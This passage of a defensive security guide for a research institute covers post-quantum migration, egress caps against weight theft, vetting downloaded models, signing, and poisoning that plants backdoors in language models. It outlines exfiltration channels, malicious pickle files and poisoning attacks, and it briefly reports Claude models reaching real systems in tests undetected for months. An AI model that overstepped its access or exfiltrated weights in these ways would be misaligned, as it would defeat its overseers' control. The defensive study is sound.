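Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, points out that the NSA tells operators to look for every elliptic curve except the larger P-384 and P-521, but does not list RSA. He infers that 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256 and Curve25519, are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory may have a more innocent explanation, since none of the listed algorithms were approved for classified systems anyway and the guidance includes no claim that they have been broken,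 as Matishak and Martin (2026) observe in *Feds*.

Browser makers' later decisions support Valsorda. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announces that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will stop trusting certification authorities (the organisations that vouch for websites) that use a P-256 key. Mozilla is also moving away from P-256, though it said it had no inside information, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). The same article quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who thinks the curves have been "partially weakened" but sees no sign of a practical break. Some of the relevant mathematics is already public. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an October preprint from researchers in Bochum with a faster method for attacking elliptic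 curves in general, but it does not estimate how much computation an attack on P-256 would take.

The warning is a good reason for an institute to replace these curves now, even without settling this argument, because it would have to replace them within a few years anyway.

RSA seems safer for now, if the keys are long enough. Garrett (2026) says in *What do we do with keys?* that Chrome will keep trusting certification authorities that use 2,048-bit RSA keys, though it rejects 1,024-bit ones. The NSA accepts 3,072-bit keys as a stopgap, and 2,048-bit keys only where old systems can't handle longer ones.

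### Anthropic's result on the new standards

Two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published an attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, which alarmed people who were about to adopt them. Both standards use structured lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions with extra regularity that makes calculations faster. Anthropic's models found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that regularity.

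The faster method helps only when each structured component is enormous. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep that size fixed at 256 and add components for more security, so the method doesn't help at the sizes in use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the weakest versions would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. Anthropic and OpenAI say the result is unrelated to the weaknesses behind the NSA's warning.

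The result still matters for planning. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said it had less long-term confidence in structured lattices but called the two standards among the strongest public-key algorithms available. The review group expects the attack to improve. It recommends continuing the move, choosing the highest security level each application can support, and designing systems so that algorithms can be replaced quickly. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, warned people already using these standards that a rushed change was more likely to expose their data than the attack was.

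### Which research data is exposed

An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it years later, which the NSA calls "harvest now, decrypt later". This threatens key exchange most. Forged signatures can do harm only once someone is able to forge them, so it is enough to replace signature schemes before then.

| Material | Exposed to later decryption? |
|---|---|
| Shards under AES-256, with data keys wrapped by an AES-256 master key | No known practical attack |
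| The same shards, with data keys wrapped by an RSA or elliptic-curve key | Yes, if someone copied the shards and the wrapped keys |
| Hospital data sent over a connection without post-quantum key exchange | Yes, if someone recorded the traffic |
| A published model | No, because it isn't secret, but its signature will need replacing |

The table's first row needs a qualification because the KMS sends readable data keys to jobs over the network. If that connection uses an old key exchange, someone who recorded the traffic and copied the shards could eventually recover the keys and decrypt the shards.

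How much this matters depends on how long the data must stay secret. An unreleased model may be out of date in two years, but patient records and genetic data stay sensitive for decades. A transfer of such data that someone recorded last year is already a problem, because migrating now can't protect the recorded copy. The institute should note such transfers in its inventory and tell the hospital about them.

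### An order of migration for an institute

Executive Order 14412, which President Trump signed in June 2026, started a faster move to post-quantum cryptography in the US government. Under the accompanying memo, agencies must change key exchange on their most important systems by the end of 2030 and signatures by the end of 2031, with the rest to follow by 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also gives large organisations until 2035, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* reports. Few institutes have to meet these dates, and those with patient data should move sooner. A sensible order would be:

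1. **List the algorithms.** Add to the inventory which algorithm protects each connection, certificate, signing key and wrapped data key.
2. **Change key exchange.** Start with the connections to the KMS and the hospital, then remote logins and storage. Servers need TLS 1.3, because the new hybrid methods don't work with older versions, as iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* explains. Valsorda recommends X25519MLKEM768, which combines an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. The exchange stays secret as long as either of the two holds.
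3. **Rewrap exposed data keys.** Move any that depend on RSA or elliptic curves to an AES-256 master key.
4. **Replace website certificates.** Before 15 March 2027, check that no certification authority in the chain uses P-256.
5. **Replace signing and SSH keys.** Use ML-DSA where the software supports it, and otherwise RSA with 3,072 bits or P-384. Then remove the old keys from every list of trusted keys, because a forger can use whichever one a system still accepts.
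6. **Deal with hardware.** Ask for post-quantum support in everything new. Isolate and monitor machines that can't be updated, as the NSA advises in CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

Organisations with old hardware may have to choose between keeping a weak key in a security chip and keeping a strong key on a disk. According to Garrett, most security chips more than a couple of years old support only RSA-2048 and P-256. He estimates that extracting a key from such a chip costs at most some tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs more than that, the weak key in the chip is still safer, but only a small circle of people know how much breaking it costs.

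The first two steps are mostly updates and settings, and a small IT team could finish them in weeks. They shouldn't delay fixes for serious software flaws, which Valsorda thinks may still matter more. Getting into an institute through an unpatched server or a leaked token takes much less effort than breaking an elliptic curve.

To check the work, a tester tries to connect to the KMS and the hospital transfer server with a program that offers only the old key exchange, and then tries to log in with an SSH key of the retired type. Both attempts should fail. The tester also asks the storage administrator to open a copied shard and the key administrator to unwrap its data key, and the KMS should refuse both. Finally, before anyone destroys the old master key, the institute switches one checkpoint to a new master key, disables the old one, and loads the model. If the model doesn't load, some of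 the 320 data keys still depend on the old master key.

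## Limiting what can leave the systems that hold model weights

Encryption doesn't stop an intruder who can read the weights from a running machine's memory, but the intruder still has to send them out. Weights are unusually large, and Anthropic describes its own as multi-terabyte. An organisation can therefore restrict egress, the network traffic that leaves a protected system, so tightly that stealing a model takes months, which leaves time to notice the theft.

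### How long a theft takes

A thief sending data at 100 megabits a second can copy a one-terabyte file in about 22 hours. If only 1 GB may leave each day, an average of 93 kilobits a second, the same file takes 1,000 days. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 GB, however they got in.

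However, a thief doesn't need an exact copy. Developers already shrink weights to a half or a quarter of their size to make models cheaper to run. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that a thief willing to retrain the model afterwards can shrink them much further. They cut a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15. After retraining, it scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, down from 56.5. They describe the compression as 16-fold, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

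A model with 7 billion parameters did worse. At about 1.5 bits per parameter, its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 on a test where guessing gives 25, but the researchers retrained it on only a twentieth as much text. Their most alarming figure, 160-fold compression of a 70-billion-parameter model, is extrapolated from how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals. They did not fully evaluate that model.

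| Compression | Size of a 1 TB model | Time at 100 megabits a second | Time under a cap of 1 GB a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 TB | 22 hours | 1,000 days |
| 4-fold | 250 GB | 5.6 hours | 250 days |
| 16-fold | 62.5 GB | 1.4 hours | 63 days |
| 160-fold (extrapolated) | 6.25 GB | 8 minutes | 6 days |

To set a daily cap on outgoing data, an organisation can divide the size of the smallest useful copy of the model by the number of days it needs to notice and stop a theft. For a 1 TB model that can be compressed 16-fold and a theft that takes 30 days to stop, the result is about 2 GB a day. The cap should be lower than that to leave a margin.

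Thirty days may be optimistic. Claude models have reached real systems during tests, and the earliest of these incidents, in April 2026, went undetected for roughly three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Nobody stole weights in that case, but over 90 days a cap of 1 GB a day would let out 90 GB, enough for a 16-fold compressed copy of a 1.4 TB model.

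Brown and colleagues also modelled a thief who hides pieces of a 3.6 TB model in the ordinary answers of a public text service. Under their assumptions, the thief could extract about 600 MB a day, so the full model would take 6,000 days and a copy 32 times smaller would take 188. If the defender has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing each day, the thief has about an 83 percent chance (0.999¹⁸⁸) of extracting the smaller copy undetected. Raising the daily chance of detection to 1 percent reduces this to 15 percent. The 0.1 percent figure is an assumption, and the calculation keeps it constant however much the thief sends, but the result shows why a cap needs good monitoring.

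A cap on outbound data protects smaller models less. The 132-gigabyte version of Apertus would take 132 days to leave at 1 GB a day, but only about eight with 16-fold compression. An adapter, a small set of extra weights from fine-tuning, may be a few hundred megabytes and could leave in an afternoon. A cap does not protect credentials.

### Six controls, in order

Every place that holds the weights needs its own limits, so the first step is to delete copies nobody needs. Anthropic also uses its cloud providers' policy settings to stop anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter.

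**Separate networks.** The weight store and the machines that train or run the model go on their own network, away from email, web browsing and ordinary research. The SL5 standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, takes this furthest. It would cut the whole research network off from the outside and put the weights in "Weight Enclaves" within it. Only work that needs the weights directly, such as training or studying a model's internal workings, happens in an enclave, and only signed code runs there. Each enclave stays in one building and has no direct network link to other enclaves. Data too large for an enclave's outbound limit has to travel on encrypted physical media.

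A firewall refuses every outbound connection from the restricted network unless a rule allows it. This makes it harder for an intruder's software to send data out or receive instructions. Provos (2026), in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, examined 70 breaches and judged that this rule, hardware-backed login and a ban on unapproved programs could together have prevented or seriously hindered more than 65 percent of them. That is one expert's judgement after the event, and it doesn't separate the effect of the firewall rule from the other two. The firewall also has to restrict inbound connections, because blocking outbound ones doesn't stop someone outside from connecting in and downloading a file.

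**Approved destinations.** Each exception should name a destination, a purpose, an owner and an end date. Approving a whole cloud provider is too broad, because a thief can open an account there. Linwei Ding's uploads went to a personal account on his employer's cloud. The rule should therefore name the organisation's account or storage folder, if the provider's settings allow it. For incoming requests, Anthropic rejects operations on sensitive resources from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials are valid.

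**Volume limits.** A cap on outbound data should apply to the total leaving the network, across all users and destinations. Otherwise ten accounts can each send the full allowance. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the cap, so that it holds even if an intruder controls the software on both sides of that hardware. They leave the size of the cap to each organisation and list it as an open question. Most institutes will have to set the cap in a firewall or gateway instead. Changing it should then require two people, as changing a key's permissions does.

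**Alarms on unusual transfers.** An alarm should go off well below the cap. It should count totals over days and weeks, because intruders often split files to avoid attention. *Data Transfer Size Limits*, an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists one malicious program that divides anything over 1.33 MB into pieces of at most 512 KB. New destinations and transfers from machines that normally send nothing should also trigger an alarm. Somebody has to respond to alarms, including at weekends, and needs the authority to cut the connection before finding out who is responsible.

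If weights are stolen anyway, a watermark in them may help trace the stolen copy. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit mark that could record when and where a copy was in use. The mark took a tenth of a second to compute and survived light retraining, but they did not test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

### What Anthropic has done

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes egress limits as preliminary and more experimental than the company's other controls. To set the limits, the company had to find out how data was leaving its systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Any organisation could expect that benefit, even from a generous limit. The company expected the limits to become tight enough "over time" to make it very difficult to steal model weights before being detected, which implies that they weren't yet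 that tight. It was also still working to reduce exceptions to its security controls.

The limits were still among Anthropic's ten main controls for weights in August 2026. According to ai.rud.is, the public version of that month's risk report omits caveats on six of the ten and does not identify which six, so outsiders can't tell how tight the limits are.

Full isolation has proved harder. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype and run workloads in it to measure the loss in productivity, though it had not focused on corresponding physical security. It plans to start running models for use in isolated environments soon.

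### Public services, packages and shared systems

A cap on total outgoing data can't by itself prevent the theft of weights from a large public service, because the answers it sends to users can take up nearly as much data as the weights. Brown and colleagues assume 100 million daily users who each receive ten pages of text, or 30 KB. That comes to 3 TB a day, and their model is 3.6 TB. Even if the text were compressed to a tenth of its size, 300 GB would leave each day, which is more than the size of the weights after 32-fold compression.

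Upload limits can make model weights harder to steal. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an early argument for them from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, proposes an inner system that holds the weights and an outer one that deals with users. Only compressed answers pass between them. A thief would have to alter real answers or create a great deal of fake traffic, and either might attract attention. The 2024 article estimates a chance of about 25 percent that upload limits could cheaply prevent theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in, and about 60 percent that they would be a useful line of defence.

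Images, voice and video need much more bandwidth than text. In Brown and colleagues' model, allowing one image per user per day cuts the time needed to steal the 32-fold compressed copy from 188 days to less than four. They suggest generating images, voice and video on separate machines, so that the system with the main model's weights sends only text.

Rinberg and colleagues tested a more extreme restriction, in which a strong model answers only ten yes-or-no questions from a weaker one. On easier benchmarks, the weaker model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had previously failed but a stronger model had solved. Much of this gain came from the extra thinking, though. On one set of algebra problems, the weaker model did about as well when it answered its own questions. The tests covered only maths, science and code, so the method is far from ready to replace a normal public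 service.

Defenders can also check the model's answers for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes a way to estimate how likely it is that the claimed model honestly produced each token. A defender can use these estimates to calculate an upper limit on how much data an intruder could hide in normal traffic. The method doesn't help if revealing its weights is part of the model's intended behaviour. Anthropic has built a prototype of this kind of check that runs on its live service.

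Researchers mostly need to bring data in, which is easier to allow. An internal mirror, a server with copies of approved packages, can supply the restricted network without giving it internet access. The mirror should download only packages on a fixed list, because a request for an invented package name can carry data out. If researchers run their analysis inside the restricted network, only scores and charts have to leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining results and removing the model's intermediate reasoning before anything leaves an enclave. A larger export can go through the two-person procedure for copying weights.

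Shared services are easy to miss because they are inside the organisation. If the restricted network can write to a log server, backup system or shared folder that a less protected machine can read, data can leave through it in two steps. Model platforms can create the same problem. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* showed how a poisoned model deployed on Google's Vertex AI platform could steal the deploying team's other models and adapters. The institute should list every service that both networks can reach, then remove each connection, make it one-way, or count its traffic towards the cap.

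### A version for a university cluster

A university can limit daily exports from the few machines that hold unpublished models. It can't put a cap of 1 GB a day on a cluster where climate scientists move terabytes, and published models don't need one. Suppose the 60-person institute's patient model is 132 GB, the same size as Apertus, and its project exports 50 MB of scores, charts and logs on a busy day. A cap of 250 MB a day would allow five times that amount. At that rate, the full model would take 528 days to leave, and a copy compressed 16-fold would take 33 days. With a cap of 1 GB a day, the compressed copy could leave during a two-week winter break.

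The project gets its own group of machines with no direct internet access. They use the package mirror and one gateway, which connects only to a short list of approved destinations. This project's accounts can't use the cluster's fast data-transfer machines. The gateway alerts two named people when more than 200 MB leaves in a day or 700 MB in a week. If the cluster's operator can't separate the machines, a small server on its own network may be cheaper than rebuilding the cluster.

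The hospital records need more than a cap, because the text of thousands of patient notes may fit into one day's allowance. The approved destinations and the second person's check on exports matter more than the cap for these records.

### Testing with a harmless file

The misconfigured test environment that Anthropic reported in July 2026 is a good reason for an organisation to test its limits as well as read the settings. NIST's control on preventing data theft, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt, also requires regular tests. The institute could do this:

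1. Get written permission from the cluster's operator, and set up a receiving server outside the cluster that the institute controls.
2. Fill a 2 GB file with random data, which compression can't shrink, and record its fingerprint.
3. Try to send it from a restricted machine to the receiving server, which isn't on the approved list. Nothing should arrive.
4. Approve the server temporarily and try again. The transfer should stop at 250 MB.
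5. The next day, send the file in 20 pieces of 100 MB from several accounts. The total should still stop at 250 MB.
6. In a later week, send 150 MB a day. The weekly alarm should go off on the fifth day.
7. Try to get the file out through the log server, the mirror and the shared folders. Then remove the temporary approval and delete every copy of the file.

The tester compares what reached the server with what the gateway counted, and records when each alarm went off and when someone acted on it. If nobody responds for four days, a real thief could take another 1 GB even if the cap works.

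Passing the test shows only that the limits worked on the tested routes that day. Sending a random file doesn't test whether they would stop a careful thief who hides the data in traffic that looks normal. The test also doesn't cover someone who physically removes a disk or an administrator who changes the cap. A new firewall rule or shared service can open another route, so the institute should repeat the test after every network change.

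## Checking models and datasets from outside, and signing your own

The package mirror controls how outside software enters a restricted network, and models and datasets need similar controls. Research groups download both all the time, and opening one of these files can run a stranger's code. On a researcher's laptop, that code can read every token and key stored there.

### How opening a file can run code

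Python programs often save their data with pickle, a format built into the language. PyTorch, one of the main libraries for building models, saves its files this way. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. Most are harmless, such as creating a list or adding a number to it. But one kind imports a function already installed on the machine, and another calls it with values from the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that imports the function for running operating-system commands and passes it a command. The command runs while the model loads, before anyone has used it.

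Some models also come with their own Python code, because a new design may need calculations that the standard libraries lack. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, runs this code only if the user sets `trust_remote_code=True`, and the code can then do anything the user can. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found such code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. A laboratory rarely needs one of these models, so it can usually have someone read the code first.

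Datasets can also carry code, in a loading script that downloads and arranges the data. Hugging Face's `datasets` library stopped running these scripts with version 4.0 in July 2025, but older versions can still run them. A malicious dataset contributed to the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face.

Even a model's settings may contain a small program. Most chat models have a template, written in a language called Jinja, that arranges a conversation into the layout the model expects. The loading software should tightly restrict what the template can do. In 2024 `llama-cpp-python`, a popular library for running models on ordinary computers, did not, so a template inside a model file could run commands until the developers fixed the library.

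### What safetensors prevents

The Safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of them. Each file starts with the name, size and position of each of the model's arrays, followed by their values. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so loading the weights doesn't run the publisher's code. Organisations should prefer it to pickle when they have the choice.

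| Risk | Pickle | Safetensors |
|---|---|---|
| Code runs when the weights load | Yes | No, barring a flaw in the loading software |
| Code runs from other files in the repository | Yes | Yes |
| Someone has altered the weights or planted a backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| The publisher is an impostor | Yes | Yes |

Many repositories also contain a pickle copy of the same weights. According to *PickleBall* (2025), publishers often keep the old file after converting a model, and repositories with both formats had 1.70 billion downloads a month. An old script may still load the pickle copy, so it is best not to download it.

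Other formats that avoid pickle can be less safe than they look. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, examined Keras and Skops, two tools that describe a whole model in JSON, a plain text format. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a model file run code, because the tools turned the text back into Python functions without enough checks. Google's security team told them that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code". Safetensors is safer mainly because it stores only a model's weights, not instructions for rebuilding the whole model.

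If only a pickle file exists, PyTorch's weights-only mode is worth using, but on an isolated machine. The mode, now the default, refuses most functions that a file tries to import. It has had flaws, including one in April 2025 that let a file run code anyway. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) describes another way to bypass it.

### The fake OpenAI repository

In May 2026 a repository called `Open-OSS/privacy-filter` reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list. Its description copied that of Privacy Filter, a real OpenAI model, almost exactly, but asked users to run a script. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the script printed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. On Windows, the command installed a program that stole browser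 passwords, login cookies, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. On Linux and macOS it failed silently.

HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI, reported that the malicious repository had about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and called both numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two auto-generated patterns. This is strong evidence that the likes were fake, but HiddenLayer gave no similar evidence about the downloads. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* repeats the warning about inflation. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* omits it and uses the 244,000 downloads to show how far a crude attack can spread. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because a download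 did no harm until someone ran the script on Windows.

A safer file format would not have helped. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a nearly identical script, and five of them had names advertising GGUF, another format for storing weights as data. Recording the exact version of the repository would not have been enough, because the harmful command was on the text-sharing site, where the attacker could replace it without changing any file on Hugging Face.

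### The flaw in the Transformers library

The attack through the fake repository worked only if users ran a script. Attackers could exploit CVE-2026-4372 (a CVE number identifies a publicly known software flaw) when a user loaded a model with the normal command, even with `trust_remote_code` switched off.

Each model on Hugging Face normally has a `config.json` file with settings such as the number of layers. The Transformers library copied every entry in this file into its own settings, including `_attn_implementation_internal`, which was meant only for internal use. This entry could name another repository with faster code for attention, a central calculation in language models, and Transformers would download that repository and run its code. An attacker could therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loaded the model by adding one line to its settings file, whatever the format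 of the weights.

Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says it affects versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, and only where the optional package `kernels` is installed. NVD's *CVE-2026-4372 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto's range is probably more accurate, because the company traced the vulnerable code to the release that introduced it. Updating to 5.3.0 or later fixes the flaw in either case.

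Pluto counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions, but only about 1.7 million of `kernels` in the same period. The smaller number is a better guide to how many machines were exposed, although Pluto points out that the exposed machines include many of the most valuable ones. Its report demonstrates the attack but doesn't describe anyone using it on a real victim.

Hugging Face released a fix on 4 March 2026, within ten days of Pluto's report, but the CVE entry appeared only on 24 May. For those 81 days, the main public sign of the problem was a line in the release notes that mentioned "a security vulnerability" among routine fixes. Even a laboratory that responded to every official warning would have stayed exposed throughout that period, unless it updated for another reason or loaded new models on an isolated machine.

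### How common malicious files are, and what scanners find

Few model files on Hugging Face seem to be malicious. For *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) loaded 77,974 model files from the platform and watched what each did to the computer. They flagged 23, about one in 3,400, and confirmed by hand that all 23 were malicious. The effects ranged from running commands to giving an attacker remote control. The true share could be higher, since they left out files that were over 16 GiB or needed extra software, and did not test what the models did after loading.

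Pickle is much more common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based models in 929 (9.3 percent) of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. Hugging Face's scan had labelled 21 of these files "unsafe", but all of them turned out to be harmless.

Qin and colleagues also compared three existing scanners with their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the models that each scanner could read.

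| Scanner | Models it could read | Harmless models flagged | Malicious models missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The older scanners mostly check which functions a file imports. This causes false alarms, because a function that attackers use may also have a legitimate use in rebuilding a model. DITTO follows the file's instructions without carrying out the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to check whether the instructions make sense for loading a model. Its accuracy depends on the language model. With GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that did no damage, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes.

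Because malicious files are rare, even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms. If one file in 3,400 is malicious, 100,000 files contain about 30. A scanner that catches them all and flags 0.7 percent of the harmless ones raises about 730 alarms, of which one in 24 is real. At PickleScan's false-alarm rate, about one in 1,000 would be real. These rates may overstate false alarms for ordinary downloads, since the test set included many files that Hugging Face's scanners had failed to process or had wrongly flagged. Still, someone has to check each alarm, and people who see hundreds of false ones will stop checking.

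A clean scan does not prove that a model is safe either. The most evasive attack by Pradhan and colleagues got past 63 percent of the ten scanners they tried. In the 2025 study, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two attacks on Skops to Hugging Face, with permission. Hugging Face labelled both "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. Yet 39 of the 53 practitioners they surveyed said a hub with scanners would make them more comfortable loading a shared model.

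Warnings also have limited effect on what people use. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that 3,757 (22.1 percent) of the 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged by a security database were named in public code on GitHub. Scanners are often wrong, so many of these models may be harmless, but the developers had little basis for knowing which.

### An intake procedure

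The 60-person institute could use these six steps for every outside model or dataset that it wants to keep:

1. **Identify the publisher.** Start from the publisher's own website or paper and follow its link to the repository. Check the account name letter by letter, and ignore likes, downloads and trending lists.
2. **Pin the version.** Record the repository's commit hash, a long code that identifies one exact state of its files. A name such as `main` refers to whatever is newest, so its contents can change overnight. Download only the necessary files to a quarantine folder, leaving out pickle copies and scripts where possible, and compute a fingerprint of each file.
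3. **Scan the files.** Use at least one scanner that supports the format, and treat "not supported" as "not scanned". Search the settings for unexpected entries, and have someone read any Python code.
4. **Open it in isolation.** Use a fresh virtual machine with no credentials, no research data and no route to the internet or the internal network. Load the model, give it a few prompts, and record any attempt to start programs, read unrelated files or make a connection. Then delete the machine.
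5. **Record where it came from.** Note the publisher, address, commit hash, file fingerprints, licence, scan results and the names of the people who checked it.
6. **Admit it.** Copy the checked files to the internal repository, and set training and evaluation jobs to load models and datasets only from there.

Isolation is the most important step because it limits the damage from attacks that nobody has discovered yet. It would have protected a laboratory in both of the 2026 cases. But a test that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that a model is safe. Some malware, including the program in the fake OpenAI repository, checks for signs of a virtual machine and hides its behaviour if it finds them. Other attacks start only when the model answers a prompt, so a test that only loads the model will miss them. A model that passes the tests should therefore still run under a service account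 with few rights.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare the patient model with a public one that exists only as a pickle file with two Python files. PickleScan flags the function `getattr`. Qin and colleagues found the same function in harmless image-recognition models, so the reviewer notes the alarm and checks how the file uses it. A colleague reads the two Python files. On the isolated machine, they load the weights in weights-only mode, save them as safetensors and check that the new file gives the same answers. They then add the converted weights and reviewed code to the internal repository and record the fingerprints of both the old and new files.

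Weights-only mode may refuse to load the file, even if the file is harmless. It rejected 96 of 254 harmless models in the 2026 tests by Digregorio and colleagues. If it refuses the file, the institute can choose another model or load the file without that protection, but only on the isolated machine.

Datasets go through the same steps. Plain tables and text are better than formats that need a script. If a script is unavoidable, someone runs it on an isolated machine that can reach only the addresses the script needs, and the institute keeps the resulting data instead of the script.

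Researchers who try ten models a week don't need to follow the full procedure for each one. The institute can give them a machine like the one in step 4, where they may open anything as long as only scores and notes leave it. The other steps apply only to the few models and datasets they want to build on or use with restricted data.

### Hashes and signatures

The fingerprint in step 2 is a cryptographic hash, usually SHA-256, which turns a file of any size into 64 characters. Even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different hash. The hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so if a model's hash still matches the one from intake, the file has not changed.

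A hash on its own doesn't show who made the file. If an attacker takes over a download page, they can replace both the model and the hash printed beside it. A digital signature solves this with a pair of keys. Suppose the institute releases a model with three files:

1. It computes the hash of each file and puts the three hashes in a list.
2. It signs the list with its private key and publishes the list and signature with the model.
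3. A user computes the hashes again and compares them with the list.
4. The user checks the signature on the list with the institute's public key, which they got from somewhere other than the download page.

If someone swaps the weights, step 3 fails. If they also change the list to match, step 4 fails, because they don't have the private key.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification, published in 2025 by the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, gives this procedure a common format. One separate signature file covers the whole model, including its settings, so signing does not alter the model. Publishers can sign with their own key, with a certificate from their organisation, or through Sigstore, a free service that checks the signer's login, issues a certificate valid for minutes and records the signature in a public log. With Sigstore, a small laboratory has no long-term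 signing key to protect, but anyone who takes over the login can sign in its name. Sigstore has generally used P-256 keys, so after the warnings of December 2026 the institute should check which algorithm its tools use.

A valid signature proves that someone who controls a particular key or login signed exactly these files. The user must therefore specify whose signature they expect. The people behind the fake OpenAI repository could have signed it under their own name, and a program that accepts any valid signature would have passed it.

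Signatures also protect only those who check them. Nguyen and colleagues analysed 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the recurring patterns they found included a check of the model's origin. Some projects may check elsewhere, such as when they build a container. The institute can have its internal repository check signatures at intake and its loading service compare hashes at every load, so that neither check depends on a researcher remembering to do it.

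### Provenance, and why signed models can still be poisoned

A provenance record describes how a model was made. For a model the institute trains itself, the record should list the hashes of the datasets and the starting model, the version of the code, the container, the job that ran the training and the person who approved the release. The training system should write and sign this record automatically, since people make mistakes and leave things out. SLSA, another Open Source Security Foundation project, provides a standard format for such records. The institute can sign the record along with the model.

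Neither the signature nor the record shows that the training data was sound. If someone added harmful examples to a dataset before the institute computed its hash, the hash will match the poisoned version. A model trained on that version can have a valid signature and still contain a backdoor.

An attacker may need very few documents to poison a model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data containing planted documents. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase when the data contained 250 of these documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text.

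This doesn't mean that 250 documents can teach a model any behaviour. Gibberish is easy to plant, and the researchers tested for it before any fine-tuning. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports attempts to plant harmful behaviour in AI agents. With 250 documents, the success rate after fine-tuning was zero, in single runs with models of up to 4 billion parameters.

Fine-tuning data is a more immediate concern for most institutes, because the datasets are small and often come from contractors or volunteers. In *PoisonForge* (2026), with ten poisoned examples, 1 percent of the fine-tuning set, the attack succeeded 38.8 percent of the time on average across 12 models. The poisoned models scored within one percentage point of the originals on standard tests, so an ordinary evaluation would not have revealed the attack.

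Provenance is most useful for limiting the damage after bad data gets in. If the institute records the source of each fine-tuning example, it can remove every example from a suspect contributor and retrain the model. Someone should also read a sample from each source before training, and a second person should approve any later change to the dataset.

### Testing the gate

A tester can check most of this in a day with a harmless model:

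1. Make a pickle file that, when opened, creates an empty marker file and tries to contact a server the institute controls. Submit it for intake under a plausible name. The scanner or the reviewer should stop it. If someone opens it on the isolated machine, the server should receive nothing.
2. Change one byte in a copy of an admitted model and ask the loading service to run it. The service should refuse.
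3. Sign another copy with the tester's own key. The signature is valid, but the check should fail because it comes from the wrong signer.
4. From a training job, try to load a model directly from Hugging Face. The connection should fail.
5. Pick a dataset and ask for every model trained on it, directly or through an earlier model.

The last test is likely to be the hardest, because researchers often fine-tune a model that a colleague has already fine-tuned on something else. If the institute can't produce the list within a day, it won't be able to tell its users which models to stop using after finding that someone has poisoned the dataset.

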